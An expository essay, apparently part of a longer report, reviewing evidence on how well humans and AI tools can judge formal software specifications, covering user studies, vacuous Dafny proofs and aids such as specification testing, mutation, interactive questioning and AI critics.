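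A fixed menu limits customers to the specifications its designers included. A list of outsiders with access won't show that a policy locks out the owner, or that a thief has an employee's password. To judge some findings, customers also need information the findings don't include. If a finding lists a contractor's account, the customer has to know whether the contractor still works for the company.

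### How much software meets the conditions

These specifications are easier to judge because they are short and reusable, many people have examined them, and there is an earlier text or program to compare them with. Each example meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Case | What people judge | Earlier scrutiny | Reuse | Earlier artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line | Centuries of mathematics | Its basic definitions appear throughout Mathlib | Mathlib's statement |
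| 123 libraries | One property, plus models of the processor and Linux | Programmers broadly agree that crashes are bad | 239 entry points | Existing fuzz tests |
| Signal | A set of security goals | Published work by cryptographers | Many apps use the protocol | Signal's published goals |
| lf-lean | One subtle definition of equivalence | Mostly the developers' own | 1,276 statements | The original textbook |
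| Access findings | One short finding at a time | Amazon's customers see the same kinds of finding | Every policy | The customer's policy |

Brevity is the least reliable of the four. The one-line login rule is as short as Fermat's Last Theorem but harder to judge, because "access" can mean several things, whereas a power of a whole number has a settled definition.

An earlier artefact helps most with finding omissions, because the judge can check the specification against it instead of relying on memory alone. Reuse gives many people a reason to examine a specification closely, though it also spreads any mistake they miss. Public scrutiny helps little unless some of the reviewers know the subject well.

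Much important software meets enough of these conditions to benefit. Compression, encryption and file formats have public standards. Almost any program that reads files from strangers would benefit from a proof that it won't crash or corrupt memory, and attackers often exploit those faults. Companies also put a lot of effort into moving old code to new languages or making it faster, and the old version can serve as the specification.

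Theorem goes further and argues that much of the work of adding features preserves what the software already did, so its proofs can follow from earlier ones. This seems right for the existing behaviour, and it could save people from judging the same things again with every release. But the new feature, which is the reason for the release, has no earlier version to match.

Outside these areas, the conditions are harder to meet. The rules of a hospital's scheduling system apply only to that hospital, few outsiders will read them, and the staff may disagree about what they should be. Keles expects clean mathematical definitions to become harder to find as software gets closer to its users. For a rule that an AI system must not harm anybody, there is no earlier system whose behaviour everyone would be happy to copy.

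Specifications can be easier to judge for some parts of a product than for others. Cryptographers can judge whether Signal's encryption has the right security goals, and a machine can check that the code meets them. But if the app displays two contacts with the same name and photograph, a user may send a correctly encrypted message to the wrong person.

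## How well people judge specifications

Researchers who design robots and other autonomous systems often say that people can easily interpret formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made the claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must happen and when. None of those papers' researchers had asked anyone else to interpret the specifications.

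Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, and other groups have since run similar ones. Most of these measure how hard it is to judge a specification. There is less evidence on whether judging a specification is harder than writing one, and very little on whether it is harder than judging a program's output.

### Rules for capture the flag

The 62 participants were mostly members of the public, with some formal methods researchers. Each specification limited how a blue team could move in a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red opponents, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and the specification, and chose one of three answers:

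- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because some plan that meets it loses.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.

A specification that allows a losing plan is too weak, and one that no plan can meet is too strong.

Each person judged 30 specifications and got 13.6 right on average (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%.

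Participants approved specifications too readily. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there, although they needed to consider every plan the specification allowed.

People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues review earlier work suggesting that practice matters more than courses. In Vinter's experiments with computer scientists trained in the specification language Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

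Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so the symbols in the formulas don't seem to have been the main obstacle.

Other experimenters have found that presentation matters when people only have to understand what a text says. In *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, a 2013 article, people classified ten statements, each with two possible answers. They got 9 right on average in a restricted form of English with a formal meaning, but only 6.1 and 7.1 in two programming-style logical languages. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues found that 41 students understood a formal specification faster when it included diagrams.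 In capture the flag, participants also had to work out what every permitted plan could lead to, and plainer wording doesn't do that for them.

Siu and colleagues warn against applying their percentages directly to real robots. The participants were new to the task and had only a few dollars at stake, and even the experts had probably never practised this kind of checking. On the other hand, as Siu told MIT News, the rules were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of any real system.

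In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder about the possible plans. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a simpler game and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw example routes before they answered. An answer of "invalid" required one route that met the specification but lost the game, and "valid" required three that met it and won. In one of these groups, software checked whether each route met the specification.

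Overall accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The two groups that drew routes scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the group that didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only about 15 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from drawing routes.

The exercise also had a weakness. Three winning routes do not show whether any other route loses, so someone who had overlooked the losing route could complete the exercise and still approve the specification.

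### Postconditions that an AI wrote

Programmers might do better with specifications that look like ordinary code. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Every programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description, a working program and a postcondition that a language model had written as a line of Python.

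One of the researchers' illustrations is a function that says whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model proposed a postcondition equivalent to

$$\text{result is true}\;\Rightarrow\;\exists x,y\in\text{numbers}\;\bigl(x\neq y\;\wedge\;|x-y|<\text{threshold}\bigr).$$

This postcondition is too weak because it requires nothing when the result is false, so a function that always returned false would satisfy it. It is also too strong. The two numbers in the list [3, 3] are zero apart, so the function should return true for any positive threshold, but the postcondition rejects that answer because the numbers are equal. It should have required two different positions in the list rather than two different values.

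In the experiment, half of the postconditions were too strong in this way, and the programmers judged whether each one was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Approval by these programmers is therefore weak evidence. They accepted 74% of the correct postconditions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of an AI's postconditions are incorrect, 59% of those that such a programmer approves will be correct:

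$$\frac{0.5\times0.74}{0.5\times0.74+0.5\times0.51}\approx0.59.$$

If the AI gets 90% of postconditions right, the figure rises only to 93% among those a programmer approves. These programmers could compare the postcondition with a working program, which people can't do when they approve a specification before the program exists.

Explanations in English didn't help overall. Kaufman and Murali deliberately included some that were wrong or incomplete. Programmers were less accurate with these than with good explanations, and more confident than with no explanation. De Moura hopes that AI will explain specifications to people who can't read them. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes than the older ones that wrote most of these explanations, but a reader who relies on an explanation can't easily tell when it is wrong.

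The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. These ratings rose slightly with the number of bugs the postcondition could catch (a correlation of 0.18), so the programmers had some sense of which specifications were weaker, but not a very reliable one.

The researchers had to ask about completeness separately because a postcondition counted as correct in this experiment if it never rejected a right answer, even if it accepted wrong ones. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. A postcondition classed as correct for it requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be in order without repeats. This never rejects a right answer, but it also accepts the empty list for any input, even when the two lists share elements.

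### Specifications that had already passed

Experts have missed the same fault in practice. Lahiri describes a specification in Dafny, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, *a* and *b*. One clause forbids repeats in the result. The other is

$$\forall x\;\bigl(x\in\text{result}\Rightarrow x\in a\wedge x\in b\bigr).$$

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", although a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Replacing the one-way arrow with a two-way one fixes this, because every common element must then also appear in the result. Automated measures of specification quality exposed the fault. Across the whole evaluation, they revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones caused by copying and pasting, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

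These reviewers knew the language, and their task was to rate the strength of specifications. The specification was two lines long, and both lines were true of the intended program. We can't infer from five known mistakes how often experts miss such faults, but the mistakes make it hard to blame the experiments' poor results entirely on inexperienced participants.

People sometimes accept a verified program when no one has checked that its specification is useful. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing programs in Dafny and translating them into Python. They made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming tasks, and Dafny verified 99.1% of the results.

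That figure sounds like a rate of correct programs, but it is only the share of attempts in which Dafny could prove everything it was required to prove. Of the accepted programs:

- 94.7% had no postcondition at all
- 3.4% had one that didn't use any definition from the accompanying specification
- 1.9% had one that did

A specification without a postcondition is vacuous as a statement about the program's output. Dafny still checks that the program is well formed and that it terminates, among other things, but not that it returns the right answer.

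Vempaty and colleagues point out that the remaining 3.4% aren't necessarily bad, because a programmer can write a meaningful requirement directly into the postcondition. The programs weren't bad either, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs don't explain that pass rate. The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, which may be why Claude so rarely wrote one.

Proofs can also succeed with specifications that are too weak. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several versions of the postcondition for one program, and Dafny accepted the program with each version. One was so weak that it didn't imply the expected result of any test. Bursuc and colleagues' hand inspection suggests that a human reviewer will encounter such cases fairly often.

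### Is reading easier than writing?

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a language with words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Nobody in the audience spotted the mistake, although some knew the logic.

The researchers asked people to turn English sentences into formulas in a writing task and formulas into English in a reading task.

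| Participants | Wrong answers when writing | Wrong answers when reading |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied the logic | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

All three groups made about half as many errors reading specifications as writing them. This is some of the best available evidence that reading a specification is easier.

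One rule appeared in both tasks. Whenever a red light is on, it must be off at the next moment and on again at the one after:

$$\text{always}\bigl(\text{Red}\Rightarrow\text{next}(\neg\text{Red})\wedge\text{next}(\text{next}(\text{Red}))\bigr).$$

The most common writing error was to leave out an "always". Without it, the formula restricts the light only if it is on at the first moment, so the specification is far too weak. Some readers wrongly said that the same formula makes the light blink forever. A light that never comes on also satisfies it, just as an empty list counts as "in ascending order".

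Even the researchers had trouble with "the red light is on in exactly one state". One wrong answer requires only that the light is on in some state and off in every later state, which allows it to go on and off many times before then.

Apart from the question about the blinking light, the questions in the two tasks mostly didn't correspond, so the choice of questions may explain some of the difference. Greenman and colleagues leave open whether reading is less error-prone in general. People can also translate a formula correctly while misunderstanding it. "Red is on until green is on" is an acceptable translation of "Red until Green", but many participants didn't realise that green must eventually come on.

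In a third task, participants decided whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. Of the 728 answers, 82 (about 11%) contained an error that the researchers could trace to a misconception. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found the same bias towards approval, but milder. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones, except when one group judged sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

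Greenman's participants always had a complete requirement in front of them, either in English or as a formula, so nobody had to think of a missing one. The experiment supports the view that reading formal wording is easier than writing it, but it didn't test whether a reader can spot an omission more easily than an author can avoid one.

Practitioners had reported the same difference much earlier. *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (Snook, 2001) reports interviews with experienced users of formal methods at five companies. They agreed that typical software engineers could understand formal notation without much difficulty. Writing specifications was harder, mainly because it was difficult to find a useful simplified model of the system.

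In a 2026 project, an AI wrote the specification and people checked it, which is closer to what supporters of provably safe AI have in mind. The company Succinct had developed VEIL, a tool that adds privacy to a certain kind of cryptographic proof. Its security rested on 30 pages of argument that hadn't yet been peer reviewed. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to state the main theorems in Lean and prove them.

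Claude produced the proofs largely on its own. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. The project took one to two times as much human time as writing the paper. Dalal says that even experts often need ten times as long to formalise a proof as to write it by hand.

Claude repeatedly put quantifiers in the wrong order. "For every lock, there is a key that opens it" is true of an ordinary building. "There is a key that opens every lock" requires a master key. Written formally, the two statements differ mainly in the order of the symbols at the front:

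$$\forall\,\text{lock}\;\exists\,\text{key}\;\;\mathrm{Opens}(\text{key},\text{lock})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists\,\text{key}\;\forall\,\text{lock}\;\;\mathrm{Opens}(\text{key},\text{lock}).$$

Dalal found such swaps easy to miss. Claude wrote the master-key version, but the paper had the ordinary one. The master-key version is stricter, so a failed attempt to prove it might at least expose the mistake.

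Another of Claude's errors was more dangerous. The protocol has to withstand cheating provers, which are attackers who try to convince others of something false. Claude's definition left out some of the information that a real attacker would have by a given round. A theorem about these weaker attackers is too weak and also easier to prove than the right one. Dalal reports that when a mistake weakened a theorem, Claude still proved the stronger version from the paper along the way. Succinct was lucky in this, but people can't count on an AI they don't trust to do the same.

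Dalal found checking Claude's output "significantly easier" than checking every argument in the paper by hand. The formal work also exposed an error in the paper. Succinct had claimed perfect privacy for one protocol, and had to weaken this to a guarantee that allows a negligible leak.

Yet after the people at Succinct audited an AI-written specification, they concluded that they would rather have written it themselves. Dalal advises writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand next time and letting AI write only the proofs. This counts against the hope that auditing AI-written specifications will save people much work. Level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale requires such audits.

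Part of the trouble was specific to the models used, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Claude wrote cluttered definitions and couldn't find a good way to formalise interactive protocols, so people designed that part themselves. A model that wrote clearer definitions would save its auditors much of this work. The evidence also comes from only one project, and nobody wrote a second version by hand to see how long that would take.

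### Specifications compared with programs

None of these experimenters asked people to judge a specification and then the output of a program that meets it. Snook came closest, by comparing a specification with the program's code. Snook and Harrison (2004) also published this work as *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation*.

Snook wrote a specification in Z for vehicles moving along roads and across junctions, and then a Java program with the same structure. Of 36 second-year computer science students, half received the specification and half the program, both without comments, and had to explain what their text described. On a 22-point marking scheme, the specification readers averaged about 8.3 and the program readers about 8.9. Snook concluded that formal specifications are no harder to understand than code.

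That is encouraging for anyone who fears the notation, but both groups missed more than half of the points. The specification also lacked the usual advantage of being much shorter than the program, because it followed the program's structure so closely.

The most revealing result came from three errors accidentally left in the specification, which Snook had read through but, unlike the Java program, had not tested. Two were minor, but the third treated part of the specification as a function when it wasn't one. None of the 18 readers mentioned any of the errors. Snook assumes that they worked out the intended meaning. That helps when the aim is to understand a document, but an auditor has to notice what is actually written.

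Running a program can reveal faults that people and proofs have missed. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separately written specification. On one set of programming problems, it produced 1,545 fully verified programs in Rust, of which 229 (15%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 124 of 1,080 (11%) failed. The translation into Rust or faulty tests may have caused some of these failures, but inadequate specifications probably caused others.

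Good output doesn't guarantee a good specification either. Of the 1,316 programs in the first set that passed the hidden tests, only 535, or 41%, also passed a fuller set of checks, which included whether the postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Someone who tried the other 781 programs might be satisfied with them. But if an AI later rewrote one to make it faster, and proved that the new version met the same specification, the new version might still behave worse than the old one.

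The compression library lean-zip, which Claude converted to Lean, has had a much harsher test. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how the blogger removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that an AI agent wouldn't know anyone had verified it, and told the agent to look for faults. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the software on more than 105 million semi-random inputs and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

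It did find two faults that the proofs didn't cover. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking that number against the file's size. A 156-byte file could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in the software that runs every Lean program. To store *n* bytes, it reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. But it keeps the total in 64 bits, so numbers start again from zero at $2^{64}$. If a file gives its size as $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the sum is

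$$(2^{64}-1)+24\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The software reserves 23 bytes but can then write far more data than fits in them. This part of the software belongs to the trusted base of every verified Lean program.

Someone reading the main theorem could have found a reason to worry about the first fault, because the theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, which leaves out any file from a stranger. But the reader would have had to think to ask about such files. Someone who used lean-zip only on their own files would probably never have seen the fault.

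For other faults, looking at the output is far more effective. If lean-zip never made files smaller, the round-trip theorem could still hold, and 105 million runs in search of crashes would not detect the problem. A user could find it just by comparing a file's size before and after compression.

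## Tools that help people judge a specification

Comparing a file's size before and after compression is a test of the program. People can test a specification in a similar way, even before anyone has written a program for it. Researchers have also built tools that look for gaps in a specification, question the user, compare several versions, or have one AI criticise another's work. Each of them leaves people something to judge:

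| Aid | What goes in | What comes out | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the specification | A specification and examples of correct output | Correct outputs it rejects, and altered outputs it accepts | Whether the examples are right and cover enough |
| Mutation | A specification, a program and its proof | A stricter specification that the program also meets | Whether the difference matters |
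| Questions to the user | A request and several candidate programs | An input on which the candidates disagree | Which output is right |
| Independent versions | A request | Two equivalent specifications, or a disagreement | Whether the shared reading is the intended one |
| AI critics | A request and a specification | A suspected fault | Whether it is a fault, and what the critic missed |

### Trying a specification on examples

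Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, scores a specification against examples of correct behaviour. Let *T* be a set of pairs (*i*, *o*), each consisting of an input and its correct output. The specification *S* first has to accept all of them:

$$\forall (i,o)\in T\;\; S(i,o).$$

A specification that fails this check is too strong. Lahiri then alters the outputs, for example by dropping a number from a list or inserting one. If $T_1$ is the set of altered pairs and $T_2$ contains those that the specification rejects, its completeness score is

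$$\frac{|T_2|}{|T_1|}.$$

A low score suggests that the specification is too weak. A postcondition of "true" accepts everything and scores 0.

A test for sorting might have the input [2, 1, 2] and the correct output [1, 2, 2]. Five altered versions of that output are [1, 2], [2, 2], [0, 1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 2, 7] and [1, 9, 2, 2].

| Specification | Accepts [1, 2, 2]? | Altered outputs it rejects | Score |
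|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Yes | Only [1, 9, 2, 2] | 0.2 |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | Yes | All five | 1 |
| Ascending order, rearrangement of the input | Yes | All five | 1 |
| Strictly ascending order, rearrangement of the input | No | Not scored | – |

The same-length specification gets a perfect score, although it also accepts [0, 0, 0]. Dropping or inserting a number always changes the length, so none of these alterations could expose the fault. Adding [1, 2, 3] to the altered outputs would expose it. The strict specification fails only because the test input contains a repeated number. It would have passed with [3, 1, 2]. Lahiri accepts that the method needs thorough tests and alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI make.

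Lahiri applied the method to 64 Dafny specifications, with three tests each and up to five altered outputs per test. With a few exceptions, specifications that human reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66, and those they had labelled weak scored below it. One exception was the common-elements specification, which reviewers had labelled strong but which scored 0.6. Another was a specification for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could satisfy it by returning a number far too big.

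Examples also contain information about the user's intent that a proof lacks. GPT-4's specification for "remove duplicates" required keeping one copy of each number, and it failed because the tests followed the other reading, which removes every copy of a repeated number. But examples can be wrong. One specification that reviewers had labelled strong failed because somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A person who sees the failure can correct that mistake in seconds.

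### Looking for gaps

In January 2022, Notional Finance found a flaw in a formally verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain. The flaw would have let someone spend the same money twice. The proof had succeeded despite the flaw because part of the specification was vacuous. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues cite this case as a reason not to rely on people reading specifications, and present three tools for testing specifications.

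The simplest tool analyzes the specification without running a proof. It gives its most serious warnings when the postconditions don't depend on the input or don't constrain the output at all. A postcondition that requires only ascending order triggers a warning because it doesn't depend on the input. The tool also gives milder warnings, for example when a specification constrains only part of a complicated output.

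These warnings led to the discovery of five faults in three verified systems. One was in Amazon's encryption library, whose specification allowed an encryption program to return a single zero byte for every message. The library's program appeared to be correct, but a later update could have broken it and still come with a valid proof.

The second tool helps developers prove that the specification accepts or rejects a particular case. For "ascending order", a developer might try to prove that it rejects [42, 500] as the output for [42, 1, 500]. When that proof fails, the developer proves instead that the specification accepts this output, which confirms the fault. Goldweber and colleagues went from a mild warning to a confirmed fault this way in less than an hour for four of the five faults.

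The third tool is for specifications that already have a program and a proof. Mutation testing normally means making small changes to a program and seeing whether the tests notice. Here the tool changes the specification *S* into a slightly different one, *S′*, and discards the change if *S′* accepts everything that *S* does:

$$\forall b\;\bigl(S(b)\Rightarrow S'(b)\bigr).$$

The tool also discards changes that make the specification vacuous, then runs the proof again. If the unchanged program also meets *S′*, the tool shows *S′* to the developer.

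Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be at least as long as the input. The tool might change this to "exactly as long". A correct sorting program meets both versions, so the developer has to decide whether a longer output would be acceptable, and in this case it wouldn't be. But a specification that is looser than the program's behavior may still be right, for example if it allows ten attempts to connect to a server and the program never makes more than nine.

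The three tools together revealed ten faults in six verified systems, and the people responsible for those systems confirmed all ten. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) changes the program instead of the specification. If someone changes a sorting program so that it drops the last number and the proof still succeeds, the specification is probably too weak. Goldweber and colleagues prefer to change the specification because it is shorter than the program and a machine can discard most of the irrelevant changes.

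Mutation works because the program is a second source of information about what the developer wanted. If an AI writes the program and the specification from the same misunderstanding, both may have the same gap, and the tool will then find no difference to show. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that "human intuition is always the final oracle".

### Asking about one example at a time

Suppose someone asks an AI to remove duplicates from a list, and it writes five candidate programs. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], three return [1, 2, 3, 4] and two return [1, 3, 4]. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) developed and tested TiCoder, a tool that would show the user this input with one of the outputs and ask whether that output is right. Either answer eliminates some programs.

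The tool prefers questions that split the remaining candidates evenly. If $G^+$ is the set of programs that pass a proposed test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$\frac{\min(|G^+|,|G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|,|G^-|)},$$

which is 2/3 in this example. A correct test on a list without repeats would score 0, because all five programs would pass it.

Someone reading a postcondition has to work out what it allows for every list, including kinds of list they haven't thought of. TiCoder supplies a specific list and an output, so the user only has to know what they want in that case. A missing requirement also shows up as a wrong result, such as a list that still contains a duplicate.

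Fakhoury and colleagues tested the tool with 15 programmers from industry and academia. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the correct program among those an AI had written. Without help, they chose from five programs and were right 40% of the time. When they first answered two questions about whether a proposed test should pass, and the tool removed programs that conflicted with their answers, they were right 84% of the time. They also found the task less demanding with this help, and took about as long as without it.

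In another version of the tool, users had to supply the correct output themselves. This was harder than recognising it, and accuracy was 64%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was asked whether the answer was 0 agreed, but half of those who had to supply it said 3.

The suggested answer in that question was correct, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have agreed with a wrong suggestion of 3. In a different task, both suggested outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them. One wrong answer from a user removes every correct program, so users need to be able to skip a question when they are unsure.

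The researchers had chosen questions that would each eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, and a real user can't count on that. The participants were also judging programs, not specifications, but a tool could use the same method to choose between candidate specifications by showing the user a behaviour that some accept and others reject.

Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ candidates, but the right one has to be among them. If every candidate program for the charity's address list merges a father and son who share a name, asking about them would not help TiCoder choose between the programs.

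*NeuroSTAR* (2026) replaces the user with panels of language models, which decide whether a requirement written in English is meant to allow each example sequence of events. The idea is that judging a single sequence is a more limited task than writing a whole formula. Using models saves the user time, but they have only the English text, so they can't determine what the user wanted where the text is ambiguous.

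### When independent versions agree

An AI can also write a specification many times, and people can then accept the most common version. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this fails. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 specifications, of which five were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed, so the most common version was wrong.

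In round-trip translation, an AI translates a specification into English and back into formal language, and a solver (a program that proves logical formulas automatically) checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. This check catches details lost in translation, but it can miss a misunderstanding that carries through both translations.

Dai and colleagues try to make the same error less likely to occur twice. Their tool cuts ten draft specifications into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express every draft, but they divide the drafts up differently. One might have a single term for "if the list is empty, then…", while the other has separate terms for "if… then…" and "the list is empty". The AI writes ten specifications in each language, and the tool accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. The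 researchers call such pairs of languages contrapuntal, after independent melodies that fit together in music.

The evaluation used short programming tasks from HumanEval+ and harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The table averages the results over three model settings. A specification counts as correct if it accepts every correct output tested and rejects at least one output from each buggy program.

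| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct (HumanEval+ / LiveCodeBench) | Tasks with an accepted specification (HumanEval+ / LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 33% / 20% | 73% / 49% |
| Round-trip translation | 37% / 18% | 65% / 52% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 51% / 47% | 30% / 9% |

Contrapuntal languages are clearly the most reliable of the three, but about half of the specifications they accept still fail. Many of these probably err on the side of safety. Accepted specifications that allowed every correct output caught 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that most of the faulty specifications were too strong or that the solver ran out of time. The method also leaves most tasks without a specification, though partly because the models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, often failed to write even one correct draft.

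The two versions can still share an error. When both were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time on HumanEval+, compared with 25% for two specifications in the same language. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 6% and 10%. Dai and colleagues point out that the versions in both languages come from the same drafts. If none of the drafts contains the right idea, it may be no easier to find in either language.

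How much agreement is worth depends on how often the AI is right to begin with. Suppose each version is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, and two wrong versions coincide with probability *c*. If correct versions always agree, the chance that an agreed specification is correct is

$$\frac{(1-e)^2}{(1-e)^2+c\,e^2}.$$

With *c* at 22%, this is 99% when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 82% when it is wrong half the time, and 22% when it is wrong 80% of the time. Agreement is therefore least useful on the hardest tasks, where people need the most help. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an ambiguous or confusing request is likely to mislead both versions.

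Agreement means even less if the versions aren't really separate. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one AI turned the entry requirements of clinical trials into a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program for the same requirements. In an early trial, both received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and Dafny verified 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt. When each AI read the original text itself, agreement fell to 59%, even though the same model played both roles. The strongest pair of models agreed on only 34% of the documents.

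Some of this disagreement arose because Maji told one AI to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer limits that doctors would take for granted. In one other case, a program passed only because it called the specification's own definition, so it was bound to agree. Dafny accepted the proof, but a separate check caught the shortcut.

Disagreement between specifications can be more useful than agreement if it leads to a good question. One HumanEval+ task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description doesn't cover an empty word. For that case, eight of ten specifications in one of the two contrapuntal languages required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". Collecting more votes wouldn't show which answer the user wants, but asking the user once would.

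### AI writers and AI critics

By 2026, AI agents could write reasonable specifications for most short programming tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 problems with human-written Lean specifications. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that counted as valid for 159 problems (98.8%). The benchmark's own standard requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to the human version, which Claude could produce for only 67 problems (41.6%).

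The difference comes from how the researchers defined "valid". When Claude couldn't prove its specification equivalent to the human one, it had to explain why. The specification still counted as valid if Claude argued that the human version was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the English. The 98.8% therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own work, although the researchers inspected its arguments and found them reliable.

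Claude's criticism of the human specifications has better evidence behind it. The audit found faults in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. A common fault was writing "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". For example, "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number" is impossible to satisfy when the list is empty, whereas "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number" allows any result for an empty list. Nearly all of Claude's own mistakes were about meaning, and most were missing requirements, the kind of fault people find hardest to notice.

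Trying to write a verified program revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude successfully proved programs correct against 34 of them. Comparing two specifications exposed more, but the comparison can also be vacuous. CLEVER treats specifications *P* and *Q* as equivalent if every program *f* that meets one also meets the other:

$$\forall f\;\Bigl(\bigl(\forall x\;P(f,x)\bigr)\iff\bigl(\forall x\;Q(f,x)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

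Any two specifications that no program can meet can be proved equivalent, even if they describe completely different tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications on each input separately, or showing that some program meets them.

They also asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of a problem, which a tool would need to ask the user good questions. Claude wrote up to four specifications for each of 24 problems where it hadn't matched a sound human specification in the previous run. It matched the human specification on nine of them. On the other 15, asking a user to choose among Claude's versions wouldn't have recovered the intended specification.

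CLEVER's creators had missed faults in half of their specifications, but they could confirm the faults once someone pointed them out. Leike argues that AI can point out faults too, which would let people supervise work they couldn't check alone. If a language model identifies the input that triggers a bug and the line that causes it, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. In an experiment Leike describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model.

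Having a critic point out flaws works particularly well for weak specifications, because a machine can help confirm them. Suppose a critic claims that a specification for sorting wrongly accepts [0, 0, 0] as the output for [2, 1, 2]. A proof checker can confirm that the specification accepts it, so the user only has to confirm that the output is wrong. If the critic claims that a login rule allows a complicated attack, the user might need an expert or another AI to judge whether the attack would work.

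Leike also warns that a critic may miss some problems, and that it is hard to know when to trust one on work people can't judge themselves. To measure whether a critic helps, Leike proposes adding subtle flaws to some answers and seeing whether people notice them more often with the critic's help. Researchers could apply this test to specifications by deleting a clause from a good one and asking reviewers to find what is missing.

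Others have measured how well AI judges specifications on its own. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications that it had written for competition problems. It accepted 310 of the 336 that passed a set of tests (92%), but also 49 of the 191 that failed (26%). At these rates, if half of a set of specifications were wrong, 78% of the ones the model accepted would be correct. The equivalent figure for Kaufman and Murali's programmers was 59%, though they judged different specifications and didn't have the example tests that the model had.

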